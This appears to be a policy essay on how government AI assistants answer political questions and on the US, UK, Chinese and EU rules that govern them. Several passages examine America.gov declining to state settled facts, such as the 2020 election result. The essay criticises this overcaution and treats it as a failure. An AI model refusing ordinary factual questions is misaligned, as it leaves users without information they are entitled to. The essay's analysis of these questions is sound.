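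The site's reply on vaccines was less satisfactory. Trump had claimed that the US was requiring 72 injections for children. The site correctly replied that federal health officials issue guidance and do not require 72 shots, and added that the guidance protects children from 14 diseases before the age of two. But by Legum's account, it never gave the number of recommended doses, which a worried parent would want to compare with 72. Even the grocery answer was weak, because prices had gone up, and "not fallen sharply" could lead a reader to think they had fallen a little.

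The most serious problem is that the government writes the official record the assistant relies on. The climate answer depended on federal science pages that the administration can rewrite or remove. If it did so, an assistant that faithfully reported the official record would give a different answer, even if its system prompt stayed the same. Citing the source with its date helps, because readers can then see that a page changed recently.

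Setting out the main views is the right policy for questions of value but a bad one for who won the 2020 presidential election. "Some people believe that Biden won, while others believe that Trump did" accurately reports opinion, but anyone who didn't already know the result would think it was in doubt. Saying that "views differ" on whether Obama was born in Hawaii would mislead people in the same way.

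An assistant can legitimately state the government's position when people ask for it. If it did so as a general policy, it would act as a press office while appearing to be a neutral reference source. The White House official's remark that the administration had "been clear" about 2020 suggests what the assistant would have said about that election. Its answers would also change with the government, even on facts that don't change, such as the result of a past election. Federal rules may forbid this policy for the model itself, since agencies' contracts must require the LLMs they buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

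So the policy has to depend on the kind of question. The assistant should report settled facts. On open and value questions, it should set out the evidence or the main views, or refer the user to another source, and it should attribute any government position to the official or body that holds it. Sorting the questions takes another LLM call, which will make the kind of mistakes Nesting described. These mistakes matter less if the assistant provides a link when it declines to answer. For example, if it declines to answer "Who won in 2020?" but links to the National Archives, the user can still get the answer with one more click.

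### For and against refusing

One decent argument for having an assistant refuse all political topics is that they fall outside its job. People come to a government site to renew passports and claim benefits, and an assistant meant for those tasks has no more need to discuss elections than a clerk at a passport office. Each extra subject also gives the operator more to test.

These answers can also reduce trust in the site. If the reply about Biden convinces someone who believes the 2020 election was stolen that the site is partisan, they may not believe what it says about Medicare enrolment deadlines either, even though they still need Medicare. The answers also quickly became campaign material. Five weeks before the midterm elections, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot of the reply on Biden's victory and called it a straight answer from the Trump administration. Civil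 servants have to work for whichever party wins, so they have good reason not to want their service used this way to benefit either side.

These arguments work well for value questions and reasonably well for predictions about policy, but they are much weaker for settled facts. A passport clerk might decline to discuss the election, but the passport office doesn't also publish the result. America.gov presents itself as an interface to the whole federal record, and by refusing to state the result it became less informative than the pages it reads. The risk of error doesn't justify the refusal either, since the assistant is almost certain to be right about a certified result.

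Refusing to state a settled fact is also a political act, because it changes what people are likely to believe. A site that will tell you who won the 2012 election but treats the 2020 result as "political commentary" implies that it is a matter of opinion, which is what Trump wants people to think. A filter that blocks whatever is publicly controversial also lets politicians decide what an assistant can discuss. Hoover's salary wasn't a sensitive subject until Trump claimed to be the first president to give his up. Grocery prices became a forbidden subject on Tuesday afternoon, apparently because the president had made a claim about them. Official inflation figures matter to many people, partly because the government uses them to set the annual increase in Social Security pensions.

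Refusing to answer can help or hurt trust across parties. Refusals that start during the president's speech, after embarrassing answers, look like an attempt to protect the president, even if a cached reply caused them. The same refusal rule would have looked much fairer if the operators had published it before launch and applied it evenly.

Testers can easily check whether an assistant is even-handed by swapping the names in a question. The assistant should treat "Was Bill Clinton impeached?" the same way as "Was Donald Trump impeached?", and questions about the 2016 election results the same way as questions about the 2020 results. It should correct a false claim about inflation as readily when a Democrat makes it as when a Republican does. Testers should ask each pair of questions many times, because a single pair of replies could differ by chance. A service that answers one question in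 a pair 95% of the time and the other 40% of the time has a partisan filter, even if its designers didn't intend one.

### GOV.UK Chat and British elections

GOV.UK Chat handles politics mainly through its limited sources and its guardrail's ban on political rhetoric. The ban has an advantage over a topic filter because it applies to the wording of the reply rather than the subject of the question.

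The government's decision to restrict winter fuel payments was among the most disputed of 2024, and it later restored them to most pensioners. An assistant that refused politically sensitive subjects would have to turn away pensioners asking whether they must pay the money back. GOV.UK Chat did at least answer when the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked about repayment. The rule on rhetoric should let an assistant explain who has to repay but stop it from calling the policy fair or cruel.

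Outside tests of the live service have concentrated on tax and childcare, so there is little evidence of how it behaves when someone asks whether a minister's claim about waiting lists is true. Guidance pages rarely contain the answer, so the service would probably refuse, though a link to the official statistics would serve the user better. Replies that border on rhetoric may also pass one time and fail another.

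The demands are stricter around elections. During the pre-election period, the weeks before a vote, UK officials must take particular care to avoid anything that could influence the result or appear to. Under Cabinet Office guidance for the 2024 general election, departments could leave published material online, correct factual errors in it and point people to it on request, but were not to draw further attention to it. That guidance came two years before GOV.UK Chat's public launch, and applying it to an assistant takes some interpretation.

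Answering a question from an existing page seems close to what officials may already do when a member of the public writes in. Suggesting questions to users is riskier. If the app's opening screen offered "How much more will I get from the new childcare scheme?" during a campaign, it would draw attention to a government policy. During campaigns, operators should remove such suggestions, have the assistant refuse to compare the parties' tax plans, and freeze the system prompt and guardrails except for urgent corrections, which they should log and explain. If the settings changed on polling day as they seem to have changed at America.gov's launch, no later explanation would satisfy the losing side.

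A blanket ban on election questions would do more harm than most of the answers it prevented. It would block ordinary questions about public services, such as "What ID do I need to vote?" Voters in Great Britain have had to show photo ID at polling stations for parliamentary elections since 2023. People without a passport or driving licence can apply for a free certificate, but the deadline is several days before the vote. Someone without ID who is refused an answer the week before the deadline, and doesn't look elsewhere, may lose the chance to vote.

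## Who may dictate what a government model says?

Several parties can change what a government assistant tells people about an election. The developer decides how to train the model, the agency writes the system prompt and chooses the sources, and elected leaders can give the agency orders. The main US rules on political bias in government AI deal almost entirely with the developer.

### The two principles

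President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Under the order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), federal agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two Unbiased AI Principles:

- *Truth-seeking*: an LLM must be truthful when someone asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
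- *Ideological neutrality*: an LLM must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

In December 2025 the White House budget office explained how to apply the principles in memorandum M-26-04, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of an LLM for four things:

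1. An acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model.
2. Model, system or data cards, which summarise how the developer trained the model, its known risks and its test scores.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
4. A way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

An agency could receive all four without learning how the model answers any political question. It can ask for more if its planned use justifies it, which the memo suggests is likely for models that serve the public. The optional items include system prompts, particularly any guidance on how the model should respond when reliable information is contradictory or open to interpretation. They also include the kinds of output that filters block and the vendor's bias tests, such as paired political questions with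 the names swapped. Where practicable, agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

Agencies enforce the principles through contract terms. New contracts must include these terms, and agencies should add them to old contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The order also makes the vendor pay for removing the model if it doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, but the order has no end date.

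### Whom the mandate binds

The table shows how far the mandate reaches each party that can shape an assistant's answers.

| Party | How it shapes answers | What the mandate provides |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or other vendor | Training, filters, its own system prompt | Contract terms, the four disclosures, possible termination |
| Agency that builds its own model | Training and everything after it | The agency decides whether to apply the principles, and should document its work |
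| Agency that configures a bought model | System prompt, sources, guardrails | No separate duty |

The third row describes most government assistants. M-26-04 covers an LLM that an agency buys, no matter how the agency later modifies it, but its duties concern what the agency obtains from the vendor. An agency may ask the vendor about features such as tools for adding the agency's own instructions on top of the model's system prompt.

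The mandate also has gaps. It does not apply to cities or states, so it would not have covered New York's chatbot. Nor does it apply to national security systems or to models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, though agencies should still check the open-source models. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the memo does not forbid any particular model.

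The mandate gives members of the public very little. Agencies must set up a process for reporting biased outputs, but only for "agency users", and the other feedback route goes to the vendor. If America.gov refuses to tell someone who won an election, the mandate gives them no assured way to complain to the agency that runs it. They can't sue under the order either, because it creates no right enforceable against the government.

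### Would a hidden instruction break the rules?

An agency could use its assistant's system prompt to tell it to decline questions about the 2020 election. America.gov's answers changed on launch day in a way that would fit such an instruction, but nobody has shown that it had one.

The agency would have a reasonable defence. The order bans "developers" from building in ideological judgments but does not define the term, and an agency that adds one line to a finished model may not count as a developer. Declining to discuss a subject is also not obviously a judgment about it, and an instruction that covered every election would be hard to call partisan.

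But the neutrality principle also requires the LLM to be neutral, whoever configures it. An instruction that singles out the one election whose result the president disputes favours his side. It is also hard to reconcile with truth-seeking, because the user asked for a fact and got no answer. The exemption for judgments "readily accessible to the end user" would not help an agency that kept its instruction secret.

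The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt. Read literally, the order would let a model follow a partisan line as long as users could easily find out, though false answers would still break the truth-seeking principle.

A secret, selective instruction therefore probably violates the principles as written, but it is not obvious who would enforce them. The agency enforces them against the vendor, and a vendor that objected would be accusing its own customer. Bias tests could also miss the problem. If the vendor runs its paired questions on the model before the agency adds its instruction, the model can pass even though the finished assistant treats the two political parties differently.

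### Are the principles too vague, or too political?

In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups urged the GSA to remove the principles from its draft contract terms, arguing that nobody had explained how a developer should implement or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy" (EPIC, 2026). The GSA could test models against its own benchmarks and cancel contracts based on the results, so an administration could press developers to change their models to suit its politics.

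Contractors objected on more practical grounds, since many of them resell or build on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, told the GSA that such contractors cannot "as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, wanted the whole rule withdrawn.

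The wording of the order supports the charge that it is political. DEI is the only ideology it names, and its definition of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Some of these concepts are partly empirical. Many experiments have found that employers call back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names, though the size of the gap varies. An assistant that reported this would be seeking the truth, but a nervous vendor might think it was repeating dogma. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

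Supporters can reply that the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model that refused to make images celebrating white people while making them for other races. Those are failures of accuracy and even-handedness whatever one thinks of DEI. The order also tells the budget office to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply in different ways.

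The reply is convincing where a test can be even-handed by design. With paired questions, testers only compare the two answers, so they need no official definition of dogma. The reply is much less convincing where officials decide for themselves which content is ideological. A vendor that can't predict their decision, and is penalized for guessing wrong, has an incentive to make its model refuse to discuss contested subjects at all, which would make the model much less truthful even though it looked neutral.

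### How agencies applied them in 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, includes a full contract clause. Under the clause, the model's answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for bias, with paired questions where feasible, and repeat its checks every year. It must also fix any serious bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system.

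The department's clause is stricter than the order in one way, because it has no exemption for judgments that users can see. It also protects every "viewpoint", including the false belief that Biden lost in 2020, which a truthful answer disadvantages. The clause requires truth-seeking as well, but doesn't specify which principle takes priority. A sensible contracting officer would favour the truth, but a contractor might prefer to avoid the subject.

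The GSA's March draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, while its June draft required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. After receiving more than 75 comments, the agency weakened the requirement. The final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, and drops the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If the agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply, the vendor's share of the removal costs can't exceed 25% of the order's value.

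But the GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) describes mixed reactions. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the changes with "Hallelujah" and thought they showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could call any content ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but would have less room to do so under the shorter text.

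The GSA's clause matters most for the public because the agency runs America.gov. It took effect on 19 October and covers chatbots, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, but it is unclear whether they have done so for America.gov. Even if they have, the clause no longer includes the ban on embedded judgments, which came closest to covering a partisan system prompt.

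The Pentagon followed on 20 October with template contract language that its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase, though compliance with the principles is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). No agency appears to have publicly cancelled a contract over a biased answer, so vendors still don't know what would count as a violation in practice.

### China's content rules

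China regulates the content itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of national, social and personal virtues. The measures also ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They apply to services offered to the public in China by companies or public bodies, while the US order covers only what the federal government buys.

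Some of the Chinese text resembles US contracting requirements, such as the rule that providers must take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable. It also requires every provider to run a complaints channel and publish how long it takes to respond, which the US mandate does not. But the channel is of little use to someone who complains that the government's position is false.

A technical standard sets numerical thresholds for the political requirement. Providers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A model therefore can't pass by avoiding politics and must give acceptable answers on many subjects.

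In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency published guidelines for using large models in government work, including to answer the public's questions. Most of the advice is practical. Models should assist officials and not replace them, departments should guard against invented answers, and staff should keep state secrets out of the systems. The 2023 content rules also apply to public-facing assistants.

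There is evidence that Chinese models answer political questions differently from foreign ones, though researchers have mostly tested the models and not the government services built on them. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. In September 2025 a testing centre in the US Commerce Department found that models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The department has an interest in that result, but it is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings.

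Neither finding shows that the 2023 rules caused the difference, since Chinese models are also trained on text from an internet that the state already censored. The findings also don't show how a Chinese city's assistant answers questions about a protest or a land seizure. The content rules may make no difference to answers to the most common questions, such as how to renew a residence permit.

### Is an official assistant's answer government speech?

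The US Constitution may leave an administration free to do something similar with its own assistant. The First Amendment limits how the government restricts other people's speech, but when the government itself speaks, it can choose its message and need not give the other side equal room. A health department can campaign against smoking without paying for advertisements in favour of it. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to monuments in a public park, including ones that private groups had made and donated, because the city had chosen which to accept.

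In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), about a flagpole outside city hall, the court looked at three things to decide whether the government was speaking:

- **History.** Governments have long used official publications and websites to inform the public in their own name, so this favours treating an assistant's answers as government speech.
- **Public perception.** People who use a .gov site reasonably think that the government is answering them. GOV.UK's user research found much the same about the crown logo.
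- **Control.** An agency picks the sources, writes the instructions and can change both. But no official reads each sentence before it goes out, and Boston lost partly because it had approved flags without examining their messages.

Control is the weakest of the three factors for an LLM, but the monuments case suggests that choosing what to present can be enough. A court might also doubt whether a model's output is speech at all. In a 2025 lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge declined at an early stage to hold that it was. A ruling that the output is not speech would not help citizens much, because the First Amendment gives them no general right to make the government tell them things.

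The usual justification for the government speech doctrine is that voters can replace a government whose message they dislike. This works for an anti-smoking campaign, which everyone can see. An assistant gives its answers privately, one person at a time, and presents them as neutral information. Voters can't hold anyone responsible for a message if they don't know that someone chose it. The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), which concerned government-backed beef advertisements that did not name the government. Justice Souter argued in dissent that the government should have to identify itself to be protected by the doctrine, but the majority disagreed. A court that followed the majority would probably not require an agency to publish its system prompt.

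The developer keeps its own speech rights. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a condition that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can specify how its own assistant answers but probably can't make the vendor change the model it sells to everyone else. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because vendors often sell the same underlying model to all their customers, so retraining it to satisfy the government could change what everyone else gets.

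### The limits that remain

Other laws restrict what agencies can say, although Congress wrote none of them with chatbots in mind. Spending laws forbid agencies to use their money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, applies this ban to material that is purely partisan, glorifies the agency, or hides the government's role. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban by writing a social media message for supporters to post that did not identify the agency as its author.

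America.gov is openly official, so the rule on hidden authorship would rarely apply. The rule on partisan material might apply, but the auditors give agencies wide latitude to defend their policies. An assistant could praise a tax cut the president signed, but it could not safely urge people to vote for the party that passed it. A refusal to answer is even harder to challenge, because the agency has published no message.

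The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from using their official position to influence elections, but it exempts the president and vice-president. An official who tuned an assistant's answers to help a candidate before the midterms could violate it. Proving a violation would require knowing who wrote the assistant's instructions and why, which is difficult when the system prompt is secret. Information quality rules require agencies to aim for objectivity in what they publish, but they are easier to apply to a false answer than to a missing one.

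During the 2025 government shutdown, the Department of Education inserted text blaming Democratic senators into its employees' automatic email replies. A federal judge ruled that November that this violated the employees' own right to free speech. An AI assistant has no such right, so the department could not be sued on that ground for making an assistant repeat the same text.

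## Which rules already bind government assistants?

The laws on propaganda and electioneering limit what an agency may tell people, but they don't require it to test its assistant, monitor it after launch or give users someone to talk to. For US federal agencies, the rules on those things are mostly in a memo numbered M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It covers how agencies use AI, whereas M-26-04, OMB's memo on politically neutral models, covers the models they buy. But the strict parts of M-25-21 apply only to "high-impact" AI, which usually won't include an assistant that just answers questions.

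### The high-impact test

A system counts as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, jobs and government services. For example, software that scores disability claims is high-impact if officials generally decide by the score, but software that sorts the same claims by region is not.

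Agencies apply this test themselves, but the memo lists 15 kinds of use that they must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and judging who is eligible for benefits. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the explanation.

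A system can still count as high-impact even if a person checks its output. But a footnote allows AI to be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact, as long as its output isn't actually a principal basis for the result. Many agencies have since used that reasoning.

The test is a revision of an older one. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared M-25-21 with the Biden administration's memo of March 2024, to which Friedler had contributed. They found that the new memo gave less weight to bias and equity but covered largely the same AI. It also kept the rule that an agency must meet the minimum standards or stop using the system. Its presumed list no longer includes AI for maintaining the integrity of elections.

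### Seven practices, two exemptions and a duty to stop

An agency with a high-impact system must do seven things:

1. Test it before launch, in a way that reflects how people will really use it. An agency that can't see the vendor's code or model can put questions to the service and study the replies.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
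3. Monitor the system after launch, looking for changes in how it works and in the circumstances around it.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give people affected by an AI-enabled decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and use it.

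The memo doesn't bind cities, but the first and third practices are roughly what New York's chatbot needed. None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people they are talking to software.

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the practices in place. If a high-impact use doesn't meet them, the agency has to "safely discontinue" it. The public can't enforce these requirements, because the memo governs only agencies' conduct and gives nobody else any rights.

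A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power. They must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them. The agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. The memo doesn't say how small or how short a pilot has to be. Trial labels can last for years. New York called its chatbot a beta product from 2024 until it closed in 2026. A federal agency would struggle to justify calling a nationwide chatbot "limited", though only OMB is likely to object.

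### The gap for assistants that only inform

Suppose the permanent resident who asked Emma, the immigration agency's assistant, about an eight-month trip relies on the reply and goes abroad. When she later applies for citizenship, an official who relies on her travel dates and never sees the chat refuses her because she was away for too long. Emma's reply was a principal basis for the resident's decision to travel, but not for any decision by the agency. On that reading, the agency need not apply any of the seven practices to Emma, even if Emma gives the same reply to thousands of people.

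An agency lawyer could easily argue that only the agency's own decisions count in deciding whether AI is high-impact. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact refers to an "agency decision or action", and so does the footnote that explains the test. The definition of high-impact AI leaves a little room for the opposite view, because it refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose they are, so it could cover a decision that the user makes.

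This is odd, because the memo describes risk much more broadly elsewhere. Its list of AI harms starts with inaccurate or misleading outputs. It counts risks where the AI "merely informs" a decision, and even where it "silently declines to take an action", which fairly describes an assistant that refuses a question it should have answered. Agencies may also treat uses outside the presumed list as high-impact, so an agency could apply all seven practices to an assistant that only gives information.

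Some weaker rules apply however the assistant is classified. The agency must list the assistant in its public inventory of AI uses. OMB expects the agency to have a policy on generative AI and encourages it, where feasible, to keep testing the AI products it buys. Federal standards for the quality of published information also apply.

Encouragement may not be enough. The IRS has used automated chatbots with taxpayers since December 2021, according to TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that oversees the tax agency. Bramwell reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that TIGTA's auditors found the IRS had no performance measures for its chat services and unreliable data on the chatbots. The IRS therefore couldn't show whether the chatbots worked, even after using them for more than four years.

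Social Security put an AI bot on its phone line. KFF Health News reports that John McGing, a former agency employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to avoid overpayments, which the government can later demand back. The bot gave him canned answers to questions he hadn't asked, and he reached a person only after it seemed to malfunction. A caller who gave up might have ended up owing the government money, even though no official was making a decision during the call.

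OMB chose a narrow test to cut paperwork, and a chatbot that gives out opening hours hardly needs a signed impact assessment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that OPM, the government's personnel office, sent agencies a memo in August 2026 to help those it considered "overly cautious". OPM reasoned that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the evidence and the logic and then adopts the AI's work. It concluded that even AI used to evaluate job applicants would mostly not be high-impact.

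Critics think the principal-basis standard exempts too many uses of AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology noted that a tool could strongly influence who gets hired, by summarising and recommending candidates, without triggering any safeguards. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the standard "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In the same article, Friedler suggested it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

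Friedler's version would probably cover the hiring tool, but it would not cover Emma, which isn't part of any agency process. A rule that covers assistants like Emma has to depend on something other than decisions, such as whether the public uses the system directly or how much a user could lose by believing it.

### When an assistant takes applications

The rules apply differently to an assistant that does more than answer questions. One item on the presumed list covers people's "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits, as well as decisions on their requests. America.gov is due to start taking applications in 2027, so the presumption should apply to it then, at least for services as important as Medicare.

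An agency could still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the assistant only helps with the form and an official decides the claim. OPM's reasoning about hiring would support this argument, but only for applications that reach an official. Suppose the assistant asks about household income, mistakes a monthly figure for a weekly one, and tells someone that she earns too much to qualify. If she then never applies, no official will review the mistake. The assistant's output was the only basis for that result, which is a strong reason to treat it as high-impact.

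Even when an application does arrive, the official may not have time to check it properly. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called human review "untenable" after the department lost staff. If reviewers mostly accept what the AI gives them, the AI has become a principal basis for the decision, regardless of how the decision is documented.

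The memo's rules apply to particular uses of AI, not to whole websites, so an agency could test the part of its assistant that submits forms but not the part that answers questions. Users would see both parts in one chat window. Someone might ask whether she qualifies, get an untested answer, and start or abandon an application because of it. Testing both parts together would make more sense.

More federal assistants could end up in this position. In October 2026 OPM launched a beta version of a public chatbot for federal workforce data, and it plans to integrate it with America.gov, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). A chatbot about staffing statistics carries little risk by itself, but connecting many assistants to a site that also files people's claims would be risky.

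### The April 2026 deadline

Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 federal agencies how they had complied. Responses ranged from reports of full compliance to no reply, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or stopped every use that did not meet the requirements. It had one high-impact use left, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required details for 90 high-impact systems in active use. It returned four others to development or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied to them.

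Other claims of compliance had less support. NASA told the reporters that its single high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished an independent review and that monitoring was still in development. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

Some agencies removed the high-impact label from their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. These changes may well have been corrections, since an office assistant doesn't usually decide anyone's rights. But relabelling a system takes much less work than testing it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency did it to correct a mistake or to avoid the testing.

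The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security runs some of the most contested systems in government, including an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. It had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year.

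Agencies issued few waivers and had little need for them, because they could reclassify a system or call it a pilot instead. In one case, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

The combined inventory for 2025 shows that much was still unfinished. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. They decided that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact did not meet the definition. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data, counts 16 high-impact systems with an established appeal process.

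That figure overstates the problem, because about 70% of the entries on appeals are blank. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires answers only for fully deployed systems, so many of the blanks are probably projects that haven't launched. Justice and Homeland Security, which account for 169 of the 445 systems, were also late with their updates. But among the 128 systems whose agencies answered, only 16 had an appeal process in place, while 78 had one in progress and 34 supposedly didn't need one.

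### How inventories classify public chatbots

Government Executive (2026) found chatbots among the common uses in both high-impact and lower-impact programmes, so agencies don't treat them as a single category. This fits a test based on what the software is for. The inventories usually show little about a public-facing assistant beyond the fact that it exists.

The General Services Administration is the most important case because it runs America.gov. Its 2025 inventory, which predates the site's launch, includes a plan to use AI in the public contact centre, which handles more than 2 million inquiries a year. It also lists a virtual assistant, then in a pilot, for people who need help with a government purchasing catalogue. The inventory gives each project's purpose, type of AI and stage of development, but it has no column for high-impact status, so readers can't tell whether the agency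 considered if any project was high-impact.

The Department of Labor does have such a column, and marks "No" for a planned tool that would translate documents and messages for people who don't speak English. Translation is on OMB's presumed list, but only when the replies are legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency decision. A worker who misses a deadline because the tool mistranslated the rules wouldn't count, for the same reason Emma's user doesn't.

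Some public chatbots may be missing from agencies' AI inventories. FedScoop noticed that the IRS's 2024 inventory listed a "collections chatbot", but a search of the 2025 version for "collections" found nothing. The IRS may have retired the chatbot, renamed it or left it out by mistake. GAO, the congressional auditor, separately found that the IRS had omitted several AI tools and that more than a quarter of its entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

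FedScoop also reported that a site connected to the health department sends people to the Grok chatbot for answers to health questions, and that the department's inventory leaves this out. Visitors who follow a link from a government page are unlikely to see a difference between a chatbot the department uses and one it links to, though the department could argue that linking isn't use.

OMB's reporting rules bar an agency from keeping an entry out of its public inventory merely to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. But even an honest and complete inventory contains little about an assistant that only provides information, because OMB asks about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems.

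### Rules outside the US government

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A ministry that has an assistant built and launches it under its own name counts as a provider, so it can't leave the notice to its vendor.

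The Act's much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Such systems need risk management, records of their operation, human oversight and tested accuracy. The duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them until 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported that month. Until then, a European agency could launch an assistant that assesses benefit claims without meeting these duties.

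Whether an assistant is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. One that explains the income limit for housing benefit is only giving information, but one that asks for someone's income and tells her she doesn't qualify comes very close to evaluating her eligibility, even if the agency calls the result a guide. The Act also exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. Lawyers will probably argue about this much as American agencies argue about "a principal basis".

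Finland's rules go further because they cover advice even when no decision follows. Finnish authorities have a general legal duty to advise people on how to deal with them. In 2023 parliament amended the law on digital public services to cover advice given through automated messages. An authority that gives advice through a chatbot must tell people that they are messaging an automated service and make sure that they can also get advice from a person.

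Finland has much stricter rules for decisions. Authorities can automate a decision only when the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made that judgment. The software must also follow rules that people wrote in advance. An LLM could therefore explain a Finnish benefit but couldn't decide who gets it. The rules are weakest on accuracy, because the right to reach a person helps only those who suspect an answer is wrong.

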